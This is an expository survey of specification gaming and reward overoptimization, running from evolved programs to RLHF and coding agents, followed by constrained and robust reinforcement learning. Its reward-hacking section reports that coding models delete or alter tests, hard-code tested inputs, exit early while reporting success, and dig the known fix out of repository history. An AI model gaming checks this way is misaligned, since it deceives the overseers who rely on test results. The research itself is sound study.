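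GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to the code, and its fitness function counts the tests that the changed program passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty sorting program and tested whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, stored in text files. One evolved program deleted those files, which caused the scoring code to give perfect scores to that program and all its competitors.

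In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would stop an aircraft smoothly as it landed on a carrier, by adjusting the pressure on two drums that held the braking cable. Solutions scored well if they put little mechanical stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately. They applied a force so large that the computer could not store the number, which rolled over to zero, and the simulator recorded no stress.

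Charles Ofria wanted to stop the self-copying programs he was studying from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then made the test inputs as random as those in the normal environment, but programs evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some passed the test by luck. The problem ended when he tracked copying speeds in the normal environment instead.

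This collection can't show how common such failures are, because the organizers asked for surprises and kept the best. Lehman and colleagues still think that a gap between the intended goal and the measured one is probably the most common source of surprise in digital evolution. Researchers usually closed the gap by changing the fitness function, but this didn't always work. When a group of physicists wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next solutions broke another physical law, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration.

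The errors behind these failures were systematic, not random noise. An empty list passes the sorting test every time, so repeating the measurement would give the same wrong score. Smith and Winkler assumed that the error in each estimate averages zero, but here it doesn't. The errors occur for particular solutions, and a more thorough search is more likely to find those solutions.

### Searching without an objective

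An objective can mislead a search even when its highest score marks exactly what people want. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such objectives deceptive and cite the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push your fingers together, which would lower a score based on the distance between them.

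Lehman and Stanley's alternative, *novelty search*, rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. The researcher chooses how to describe behaviour and how to measure the distance between two descriptions. The novelty of a candidate $x$ is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ in the current population and an archive of earlier discoveries:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

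Candidates in thinly explored regions score highest and reproduce. The algorithm compares candidates with the goal only to know when to stop.

Lehman and Stanley tested this on a simulated robot, steered by a small neural network, that had to find its way through two mazes with dead ends close to the goal. They compared three versions of the same evolutionary algorithm that differed only in how they scored the robots. The standard version rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, novelty search rewarded them for finishing where few others had, and the third version assigned scores at random. They ran each version 40 times on each maze.

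| Score | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | solved in 40 runs, after 56,334 evaluations on average | solved in 3 runs |
| Novelty | solved in 40 runs, after 18,274 evaluations on average | solved in 39 runs |
| Random | solved in 21 runs | solved in 4 runs |

On the hard maze, rewarding progress towards the goal worked no better than assigning random scores. However, Lehman and Stanley had built that maze to be deceptive, and they described behaviour only by the robot's final position, which takes two numbers. A search that spreads out over a small floor plan will reach every part of it fairly soon. Nobody can describe a language model's behaviour with two numbers, and most of the ways it could be novel are useless. Later methods such as MAP-Elites still search for variety but also record how good each solution is.

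Deception is a different failure from the one in Krcah's jumping experiment. In the maze, a robot at the goal would have received the best possible score, but the search couldn't get there. The search in the jumping experiment found very high scores, but for poles that fell over.

### How the warnings reached alignment researchers

The optimizer's curse entered AI through Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The 2009 edition included the example with three options and added that thirty options would raise the disappointment to about two standard deviations. Luke Muehlhauser quoted both the textbook and Smith and Winkler's correction in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a 2011 post on LessWrong, a forum that published much of the early writing on alignment.

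Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, later combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". His entry *Goodhart's Curse* applies both to a powerful agent that optimizes a proxy for human values. Such an agent will in effect seek out the cases where the proxy is too high, which tends to magnify the effect of any mistake in defining the goal. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* then split the idea into several mechanisms, starting with the random error that Smith and Winkler had studied.

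AI safety researchers reused the evolution stories as examples. In April 2018 the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna compiled a public list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which drew on several existing collections, including Lehman's. Alignment researchers often use *specification gaming* as another term for reward hacking. In a 2020 article on specification gaming, DeepMind discussed a simulated robot that flipped a block over instead of stacking it. The robot's reward depended on the height of the block's underside, which is almost the same mistake as in Krcah's second fitness function.

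This borrowing is documented, but alignment researchers adopted warnings and cases more than methods. The engineers who trained language models could not learn from either source how far they could safely optimize a reward model.

### Measuring overoptimization in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI by optimizing a language model against one reward model and using another to check whether its responses really improved. They used the second model, called the "gold" model, because checking with people would have required a very large number of human judgments. It had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, and they defined its score as the true quality of a response.

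The gold model compared pairs of responses and labelled the better one. Gao and colleagues trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which the optimizer did not use.

They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. In the other, *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The language model itself doesn't change, but picking from a larger number favours responses that it rarely writes. The KL divergence between the picked responses and ordinary ones has a simple formula:

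$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For a thousand responses this comes to about 5.9.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that two curves fitted the change in the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. The gold score rises quickly at first when $\alpha$ is high and soon starts to fall when $\beta$ is high.

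For best-of-n with the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta) = 2$, with a gain of 1. This is a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 responses per prompt. With more responses, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, and at $d = 4$ the chosen responses are no better than an ordinary one. The curve for reinforcement learning also has a single peak, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

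Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 responses, and its prediction held when they tested it with 60,000. But they did not derive either formula from theory, and the one for reinforcement learning can't be right close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had a lower $\beta$, so the language model could move further before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

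Reinforcement learning moved the model much further, as measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so KL divergence can't be used to compare the two methods. Penalizing KL divergence, the usual precaution in RLHF, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

It is also easier to score well with a gold model than to satisfy people. The experiment measures the difference between a proxy and the gold model that labelled its training data, but not the difference between those labels and what people want.

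### Noise and systematic errors

The optimizer's curse explains part of these curves. Suppose the proxy score $\hat{X}$ is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, that both are normally distributed, and that both average zero. Gao and colleagues show that a response with proxy score $\hat{x}$ then has an average gold score of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}\;\hat{x}$$

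This is the fraction in Smith and Winkler's correction. If the noise varies as much as the gold score, then on average half of any improvement in the proxy score comes from noise.

Noise of this kind makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but never makes it fall. If the gold score is half the proxy score, for example, it still rises whenever the proxy score does. Noise therefore can't explain the downturn in the gold score, but Gao and colleagues use it to interpret $\alpha$, the early slope of the gold score, which is lower than the slope of the proxy score.

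They attribute most of it to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the proxy learns to reward length. Optimization then produces answers far longer than any in the data, and the proxy still scores them highly even though the extra length no longer helps. As in the evolution stories, the error is systematic, and optimization leads straight to it.

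Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and noise with a different distribution could also make the gold score fall. Their finding that larger proxies have a lower $\beta$ is consistent with the explanation, since a larger model may generalize better to unfamiliar text.

Smith and Winkler's correction doesn't remove systematic errors in practice. If it marks down every response by the same fraction, the order stays the same and the optimizer picks the same response as before. To change the order, it would have to mark down some responses more than others, and for that somebody must know where the proxy is unreliable. Fresh labels are one way to find out. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if engineers divided the optimization into $k$ equal rounds and trained a new proxy before each. Every round covers a distance of $d/k$, so the total is

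$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The new labels add $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score. They offset the part of the loss due to $\beta$ but don't change the part due to noise. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues didn't check.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to Smith and Winkler's setting to ask how much the training data limits the gain. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. The optimizer knows only the results of $M$ comparisons and may not exceed a KL divergence of $K$. They proved that the average gain $\Delta$ satisfies

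$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are suitable for a given prompt. Optimizing harder, which means raising $K$, stops helping once $K$ passes the logarithm. Raising that limit takes a great deal of data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the possible gain by only about 40 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion, trained on $M$ comparisons, where $M$ ranged from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold score, $\log M$ itself explained 99.0 per cent, and a straight line in $M$ explained 57 per cent. The experiment therefore supports slow growth in the best gold score more firmly than it supports the exact square-root formula.

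Their proof uses a perfectly corrected proxy, equal to the average gold reward given all the comparisons, which is Smith and Winkler's corrected estimate. Optimizing this proxy yields, on average, exactly the gold reward it predicts, so the gold score does not fall with further optimization. A real reward model has no such guarantee because nobody knows the true distribution of rewards over everything a language model could write.

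### Reward hacking in current models

Reinforcement learning on coding tasks often replaces the reward model with a set of tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which engineers take a public software project as it was just before someone fixed a known bug and ask the model to fix it. The reward depends on whether the result passes tests that the model can't see.

GenProg used the same fitness function, and models are known to hack it in similar ways. They delete or change tests, write code that works only for the tested inputs, or make a program exit early and report success. *Coding or Cheating?* investigates another hack, in which frontier coding models search their environment for the correct solution instead of working it out. Engineers usually copy the whole project before reverting it to an earlier state, and if the copy still contains the later history,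 it contains the fix. A set of tests normally gives the same program the same score every time, so nearly all the error is systematic and the optimizer's curse explains little here.

AI companies keep the training recipes of their frontier models private. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that this makes it impossible to isolate what reward optimization did to those models. Outside researchers therefore train smaller, open models on tasks with known loopholes and observe the whole training process.

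One such experiment, *Countdown-Code* (2026), rewarded models with a proxy they could cheat and tracked the true reward separately, as Gao and colleagues had tracked the gold score. Most ordinary models showed little tendency to hack. When the researchers first trained the models on about 15,600 examples from another model, of which fewer than 200 (1.2 per cent) contained a hack, reinforcement learning led to much more hacking in most of them. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was an exception and hardly hacked at all.

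A model's behaviour before reinforcement learning is also a poor guide to when hacking will start. *SimHack* (2026) measures the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts are hacks. With the same starting model, that point shifted when the researchers changed the task order, the number of attempts per task or the size of each training step. Finding no hacking before training therefore doesn't show that the training run is safe.

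Teaching a model good values beforehand did not solve the problem either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers put versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, through character training, which is meant to give a model stable values, and then through reinforcement learning on coding tasks with loopholes. When they then gave the models tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that a program could pass only by cheating, the models with character training still cheated.

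## Safety as a constraint in reinforcement learning, 1999 to 2020

Reward hacking is easier when one score has to cover everything that matters. Engineers can instead measure harm separately and limit it. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and at OpenAI tried this in deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network. They gave simulated robots a task and set a limit on the damage the robots could do while performing it.

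### A reward with a cost budget

The framework came from operations research. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, studied a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller minimizes one cost while keeping the others below fixed limits. Reinforcement learning researchers usually maximize a reward instead, and write the problem as

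$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_R$ is the average total reward of the policy $\pi$, $J_C$ is its average total cost, and $d$ is the budget. A *constrained Markov decision process* is a Markov decision process with costs and budgets added.

If there are finitely many states and the transition probabilities are known, linear programming can find the best policy. The variables are the shares of time that the policy spends on each action in each state, and both reward and cost are weighted sums of these shares. A robot with cameras and joints has far too many states for this, and nobody knows its transition probabilities. Researchers therefore turn the limit into a price. The *Lagrangian* of the problem is

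$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

where the *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. For any fixed $\lambda$, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the agent pays for the cost it causes. After each round of learning, the algorithm adjusts the price:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big\}$$

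The Lagrange multiplier rises when the cost exceeds its limit and falls when the cost is below it. The step size $\eta$ determines how fast the multiplier changes.

Suppose a warehouse robot that drives at speed $v$ delivers $12v - v^2$ parcels an hour and bumps into shelves $2v$ times. Its owner will accept 4 bumps an hour. At a price of $\lambda$ parcels per bump, the robot does best at a speed of $6 - \lambda$. With $\eta = 0.25$ and a starting price of zero, the first four rounds go like this:

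| Round | Price $\lambda$ | Speed | Parcels | Bumps | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 36 | 12 | +2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 32 | 8 | +1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | 6 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 23.75 | 5 | +0.25 |

The penalty per bump approaches 4, at which the robot drives at speed 2, delivers 20 parcels and bumps into shelves 4 times. As the penalty rises toward 4, the robot exceeds the budget in every round. A larger step size raises the penalty faster but overshoots. With $\eta = 0.75$, the penalty jumps from 0 to 6, which stops the robot, then drops to 3 and rises again to 4.5.

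### Constraint or penalty

The practical argument for a constraint is that nobody knows the right price before training. An owner who knew it was 4 could have charged that from the start. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving may be the most profitable policy despite a fixed fine. With a constraint, engineers choose an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

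The range of penalties that work can be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle but penalized it for leaving a smaller safe area. With a penalty of 1, the robot was outside the safe area very often. With a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. The right penalty also depends on the units of the reward. If the warehouse counted each parcel as two points, the penalty for a bump would have to double to 8, while the limit of 4 bumps would stay the same.

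A more fundamental objection is that a single number is the wrong way to represent what people want. In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) examined ethical, legal and safety frameworks for keeping AI beneficial and found that all of them require considering several factors that may conflict. They argued for scoring each factor separately and combining the scores by a rule that need not be a weighted sum. A hard limit on one score is one such rule. Vamplew and Foale (2021) made the same argument against the hypothesis that maximizing a single reward is enough to produce intelligence.

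However, a weighted sum of reward and harm is less limited than it seems, because a robot can switch between policies at random. Suppose a robot has three policies. The bold one earns a reward of 10 and causes 10 units of harm, the idle one earns nothing and causes no harm, and the careful one earns 4 and causes 5 units of harm. If average harm must not exceed 5, the careful policy looks like the right choice, but it never has the highest weighted sum. The bold policy scores highest when the weight on harm is below 1, and the idle one does when it is above 1. But a robot that flips a coin each morning to choose between bold and idle earns 5 on average and causes 5 units of harm on average, which is more reward than the careful policy earns for the same harm.

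In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that the best reward within the budget equals the best value of the Lagrangian at the right multiplier, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy meets the constraints with room to spare. This holds even though the problem is not convex in the policy. For any two policies, there is a third whose time in each state and action is a mixture of theirs, so its reward and cost are mixtures too, and the set of achievable rewards and costs is therefore convex. As a result, weighting the cost and setting a budget for it lead to the same set of trade-offs. The result holds approximately for neural networks that can closely approximate any policy, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find the best one.

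Paternain and colleagues point out that finding the right weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem, and that a budget is often much simpler to specify. They therefore do not conclude that engineers should go back to choosing weights.

Even with the right weights, a weighted reward may not identify the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return. Choosing each move by a coin flip solves the problem. With a weighted reward, this policy is optimal only if all three places give the same reward, and then every other policy is optimal as well, including one that stays in a single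 region forever. The multiplier method has the same difficulty if engineers stop it and keep the last policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore feed the multipliers to the policy as an input and keep updating them while the agent works. If the agent spends too little time in a region, the reward for going there rises until the agent does so.

The equivalence also assumes fixed transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability can take any value in a range and the policy must meet its constraint in the worst case. In this example, the Lagrangian gives the right answer only when the range shrinks to a single value.

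### Staying within budget during training

The warehouse robot exceeded its limit until the multiplier had settled. Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep a neural network policy within its limit throughout training. CPO changes the policy in small steps, capping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies at $\delta$. It uses the current policy's experience to estimate how each possible step would change the reward and the constrained quantity, then takes the step with the highest estimated reward among those estimated to stay within the limit. CPO computes new multipliers from scratch at each step, so they do not build up from earlier violations.

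The estimates may be wrong, but a small step limits the error. Achiam and colleagues proved that

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\epsilon$ is the most that one action chosen by the new policy can change the expected future cost, in any state. This guarantee is weaker than it looks. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the permitted overshoot is 140. If the robot can incur a cost of at most 1 per step, its total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so in this case the theorem rules out nothing. Steps small enough for a useful guarantee would make learning very slow, and the practical algorithm adds further approximations.

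The case for CPO therefore rested on experiments. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in circles within a safe area or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to its limit almost throughout. The ordinary multiplier method usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training. With that method, for example, the four-legged robot roughly kept to the limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th update, and its cost then rose faster than the multiplier. In the simplest environments they also tried starting the multiplier at 1,000, which prevented violations but could greatly reduce the reward.

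### OpenAI's proposal and Safety Gym

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for *safe exploration*, the problem of learning by trial and error without causing unacceptable harm. The paper argued that constraints fit how safety engineers already work, by identifying hazards and keeping a system away from them. It also argued that safety requirements usually have a threshold beyond which further improvement no longer matters, and that a constraint can express this threshold directly. Ray and colleagues also expected prohibitions to transfer between tasks, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product gives little information about how to assemble another.

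Critics had objected that constraints only move the alignment problem, because someone still has to write the cost function, and a badly written one is as dangerous as a badly written reward. Ray and colleagues replied that methods for learning rewards from human judgments could learn costs too. They conjectured that the specification would be easier to learn if it were divided into things to do and things to avoid, but they didn't test this.

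They tested a set of algorithms on Safety Gym, their new collection of simulated environments. Its three robots are a simple point that turns and moves, a car, and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases, forbidden areas and moving obstacles. The three robots, three tasks and two levels of clutter make 18 constrained environments, and nine more have no hazards. The layout changes at the start of every episode so that a robot can't memorize a safe route. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step with an unsafe contact counts as 1 toward a limit, which was 25 per episode in the experiments.

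Ray and colleagues compared CPO with two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, which ignored the cost, and with versions of both that used the multiplier update. They averaged the results over all 18 environments, on a scale where PPO scores 1:

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above budget at the end | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
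| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The simple multiplier methods nearly met the budget, while CPO's overshoot was more than half of PPO's. This contradicted the 2017 paper, which Achiam had also co-written. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in CPO and inferred that the new environments were harder than the old ones. The comparison is limited because they tuned each algorithm by hand, ran it three times per environment, and left out a learned predictor of unsafe states that had helped CPO in 2017.

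The multiplier methods also gave up most of the reward. With Doggo, they obtained between 0 and 5 per cent of PPO's reward. PPO had learned to make Doggo walk and do its tasks, but the multiplier methods had not learned to do both safely.

### The multiplier as a controller

The multiplier methods overshot, as in the warehouse example. In most Safety Gym environments, the cost either swung above and below its limit or overshot it and settled slowly. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized the pattern from control engineering. Unless the multiplier hits zero, it equals its starting value plus the step size times the sum of all past excesses over the limit. Control engineers call this kind of correction *integral control*. The sum keeps growing while the cost is above the limit, so the multiplier peaks just as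 the cost gets back to the limit. The high multiplier then pushes the cost well below the limit, and the cycle starts again.

The usual remedy is a *proportional-integral-derivative* controller, or PID controller, one of the most widely used tools in control engineering. It also reacts to the current error and to how fast the error is changing. Stooke and colleagues applied it to the multiplier:

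$$\lambda_k = \max\big\{0,\; K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,\partial_k\big\}$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the current excess over the budget, $I_k$ is the running sum of excesses, which can't fall below zero, and $\partial_k$ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ weight these three terms. When $K_P$ and $K_D$ are zero, this is the traditional method.

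Suppose the excess over three rounds is 8, 4 and −2, so the cost has just dropped below its limit. The running sum is 10. With $K_I = 0.25$ alone, the Lagrange multiplier is 2.5, so the cost is still penalized. Adding $K_P = 0.5$ lowers the multiplier to 1.5, because the proportional term responds to the drop by subtracting 1. The derivative term acts earlier, raising the multiplier while the cost is still climbing towards the limit.

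John Platt and Alan Barr had analysed the swings in 1988, in work on neural networks with constraints. Let $x$ be the parameters, $f$ the function to minimize and $g(x) = 0$ the constraint. If the parameters and multiplier change continuously, $x$ moves like a weight on a spring. Stooke and colleagues showed that a proportional term of strength $\beta$ changes the equation of motion to

$$\ddot{x} + \big(A + \beta\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}\big)\,\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x)\,\nabla g = 0$$

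The last term on the left is the spring, and the multiplier's step size $\alpha$ sets its strength. The matrix $A$, which depends on the curvature of $f$ and $g$, acts as friction. The new term in $\beta$ is never negative in any direction, so it can only add friction, which makes the oscillations die out faster.

In Safety Gym, the proportional term removed most of the swings across a wide range of settings and kept rewards relatively high. A larger step size in the traditional method also removed them, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. Adding the derivative term prevented the cost from overshooting its limit. Stooke and colleagues documented this borrowing from control theory by naming the method after the controller and citing the engineering literature. The traditional multiplier update already behaved as integral control, although it did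 not come from control theory.

A later paper, *Saute RL* (2022), reports no significant difference between the PID method and TRPO with the ordinary multiplier, even after a lot of tuning. On one car task, the PID method had a lower average cost, 13.7 against 16.7, but its worst 1 per cent of episodes had costs of at least 83, against 64 for the ordinary method.

### What the methods assumed

Those bad episodes are possible because the budget limits only the average cost. A robot that does no damage in nine episodes out of ten and 250 units in the tenth meets a budget of 25. The robot that flips a coin each morning also meets its budget on average, although it exceeds it on about half of all days. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes stricter alternatives, such as limiting the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state,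 or requiring every step to be safe, as control engineers do with barrier functions. Average cost remains popular largely because it has the same mathematical form as reward, so a multiplier can combine the two. *Saute RL* required each episode to stay within its budget. On the same car task, its average cost was 0.22, with no cost in at least 99 per cent of episodes, and it earned only slightly less reward than the multiplier methods.

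The methods also tolerated violations during learning, despite the emphasis on safe exploration. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that standard algorithms of this kind must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Such events do no harm in a simulator, but they expected developers to start training agents directly in the real world, where unsafe events would cause harm.

The large laboratories focused mainly on language models instead. A language model without access to outside tools can write thousands of harmful responses during training without anyone acting on them. Its developers mostly need the finished model to be safe, so an algorithm that avoids violations throughout training is less useful to them. This probably helps explain why the problem posed by Safety Gym lost prominence, though commercial interest in language models must have mattered too.

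The remaining assumption, that the environment supplies the cost, fails for language models. A simulator can record every collision with a vase, but there is no comparable automatic signal for bad medical advice. Achiam wrote in the epilogue to his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), that even the best constrained algorithm could not make a question-answering system give reliably correct medical advice unless someone first assembled correct medical data and ways to evaluate the answers. OpenAI had already listed combining constraints with human preferences as an open problem in 2019, and Safe RLHF took it up in 2023 with a cost model trained on human judgments.

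## Training against the worst case, from robust optimization to preference learning

A limit on average cost still allows some very bad episodes, and a system with a high average score can still serve some people badly. Statisticians and operations researchers have long had an alternative, which is to choose the option whose worst case is best. In the 2010s machine learning researchers applied this approach to image classifiers, and alignment researchers later applied it to language models.

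### Averages and worst cases

Suppose a company has to choose between two versions of an assistant. Nine in ten users belong to one group, and the rest to another. Each group rates both versions from 0 to 1.

| Version | Majority (90%) | Minority (10%) | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.745 | 0.7 |

The average favours A and the worst case favours B. The general form of the worst-case rule is the *max-min* objective:

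$$\max_x \; \min_{u \in U} \; f(x, u)$$

Here $x$ is the decision, $u$ is whatever the decision-maker doesn't know or control, and $f$ measures how good the outcome is. The *uncertainty set* $U$ contains every value of $u$ that the decision-maker wants protection against. If $f$ measures a loss instead, the rule becomes min-max. The statistician Abraham Wald built a theory of decisions on the min-max rule between 1939 and 1945. In his theory, a statistician picks the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest.

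Herbert Scarf applied the rule to inventory in 1958. A newsvendor has to buy papers in the morning and can't return the unsold ones. Scarf assumed that the vendor knows the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of demand but nothing else about its distribution. His formula, as *A distribution-free risk-reward newsvendor model* explains, gives the order with the highest expected profit in the worst case. For a paper that costs $c$ and sells for $p$, the order is

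$$q = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{p-c}{c}} - \sqrt{\frac{c}{p-c}}\right)$$

unless demand is so erratic that buying nothing is safer. If papers cost €1 and sell for €5, and demand averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the vendor should buy 115.

The worst case for that order is a demand of exactly 90 on four days out of five and exactly 140 on the fifth, a pattern no real newsstand has. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, report that critics call the model overly conservative for this reason, and reply that the order is what matters in practice. The example supports their reply, because if demand followed a normal distribution, the best order would be 117, and the cautious vendor would give up almost nothing.

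Robust optimization became a separate field in the late 1990s. *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) makes the case for it with PILOT4, a standard linear programming test problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. One constraint contains coefficients such as 84.644257, which probably describe devices or forecasts that nobody could know so precisely. If these coefficients are wrong by 0.1 per cent in the most harmful direction, the optimal solution violates the constraint by as much as 450 per cent of the required amount. With random errors of the same size, it violates the constraint half the time.

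Ben-Tal and colleagues replace an optimization problem with uncertain data with its *robust counterpart*, in which a solution must meet every constraint for all data in the uncertainty set. In 90 test problems, including PILOT4, protection against errors of 0.1 per cent never worsened the objective by as much as 1 per cent. They caution that the decision-maker is responsible for the consequences only if the true data lie inside the set, and that a solver can handle the robust counterpart of a linear program efficiently only if the set is reasonably simple, which mostly means convex.

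### Uncertainty about a distribution

In *distributionally robust optimization*, the unknown $u$ is a probability distribution. Scarf's problem is an early example, and the company's choice between A and B also becomes a problem of this kind if the minority's share might change. If the company thinks the share will stay between 5 and 20 per cent, the worst case for both versions is 20 per cent. A then averages 0.76 and B 0.74, so the company should choose A. If the share could reach 30 per cent, the worst-case averages are 0.69 for A and 0.735 for B, so it should choose B. The better choice switches from A to B when the upper limit passes 23 per cent. If the share could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, only the worst group's score counts, as in the table.

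The result therefore depends on the range, and the data on A and B don't indicate what the range should be. The survey *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization* describes several ways to calibrate such sets and notes that both operations research and statistical learning have adopted the framework.

### Adversarial training as robust optimization

An image classifier may recognize a photograph correctly and then fail when someone changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as a min-max problem:

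$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters, $x$ the image, $y$ its correct label, and $L$ the loss. The set $S$ contains every change $\delta$ that alters no pixel's value by more than $\varepsilon$. At each training step, an algorithm searches for the most damaging change to each image, and the network then learns to classify the altered images correctly. Mądry and colleagues trace the formula to Wald and refer readers to the textbook by Ben-Tal and colleagues.

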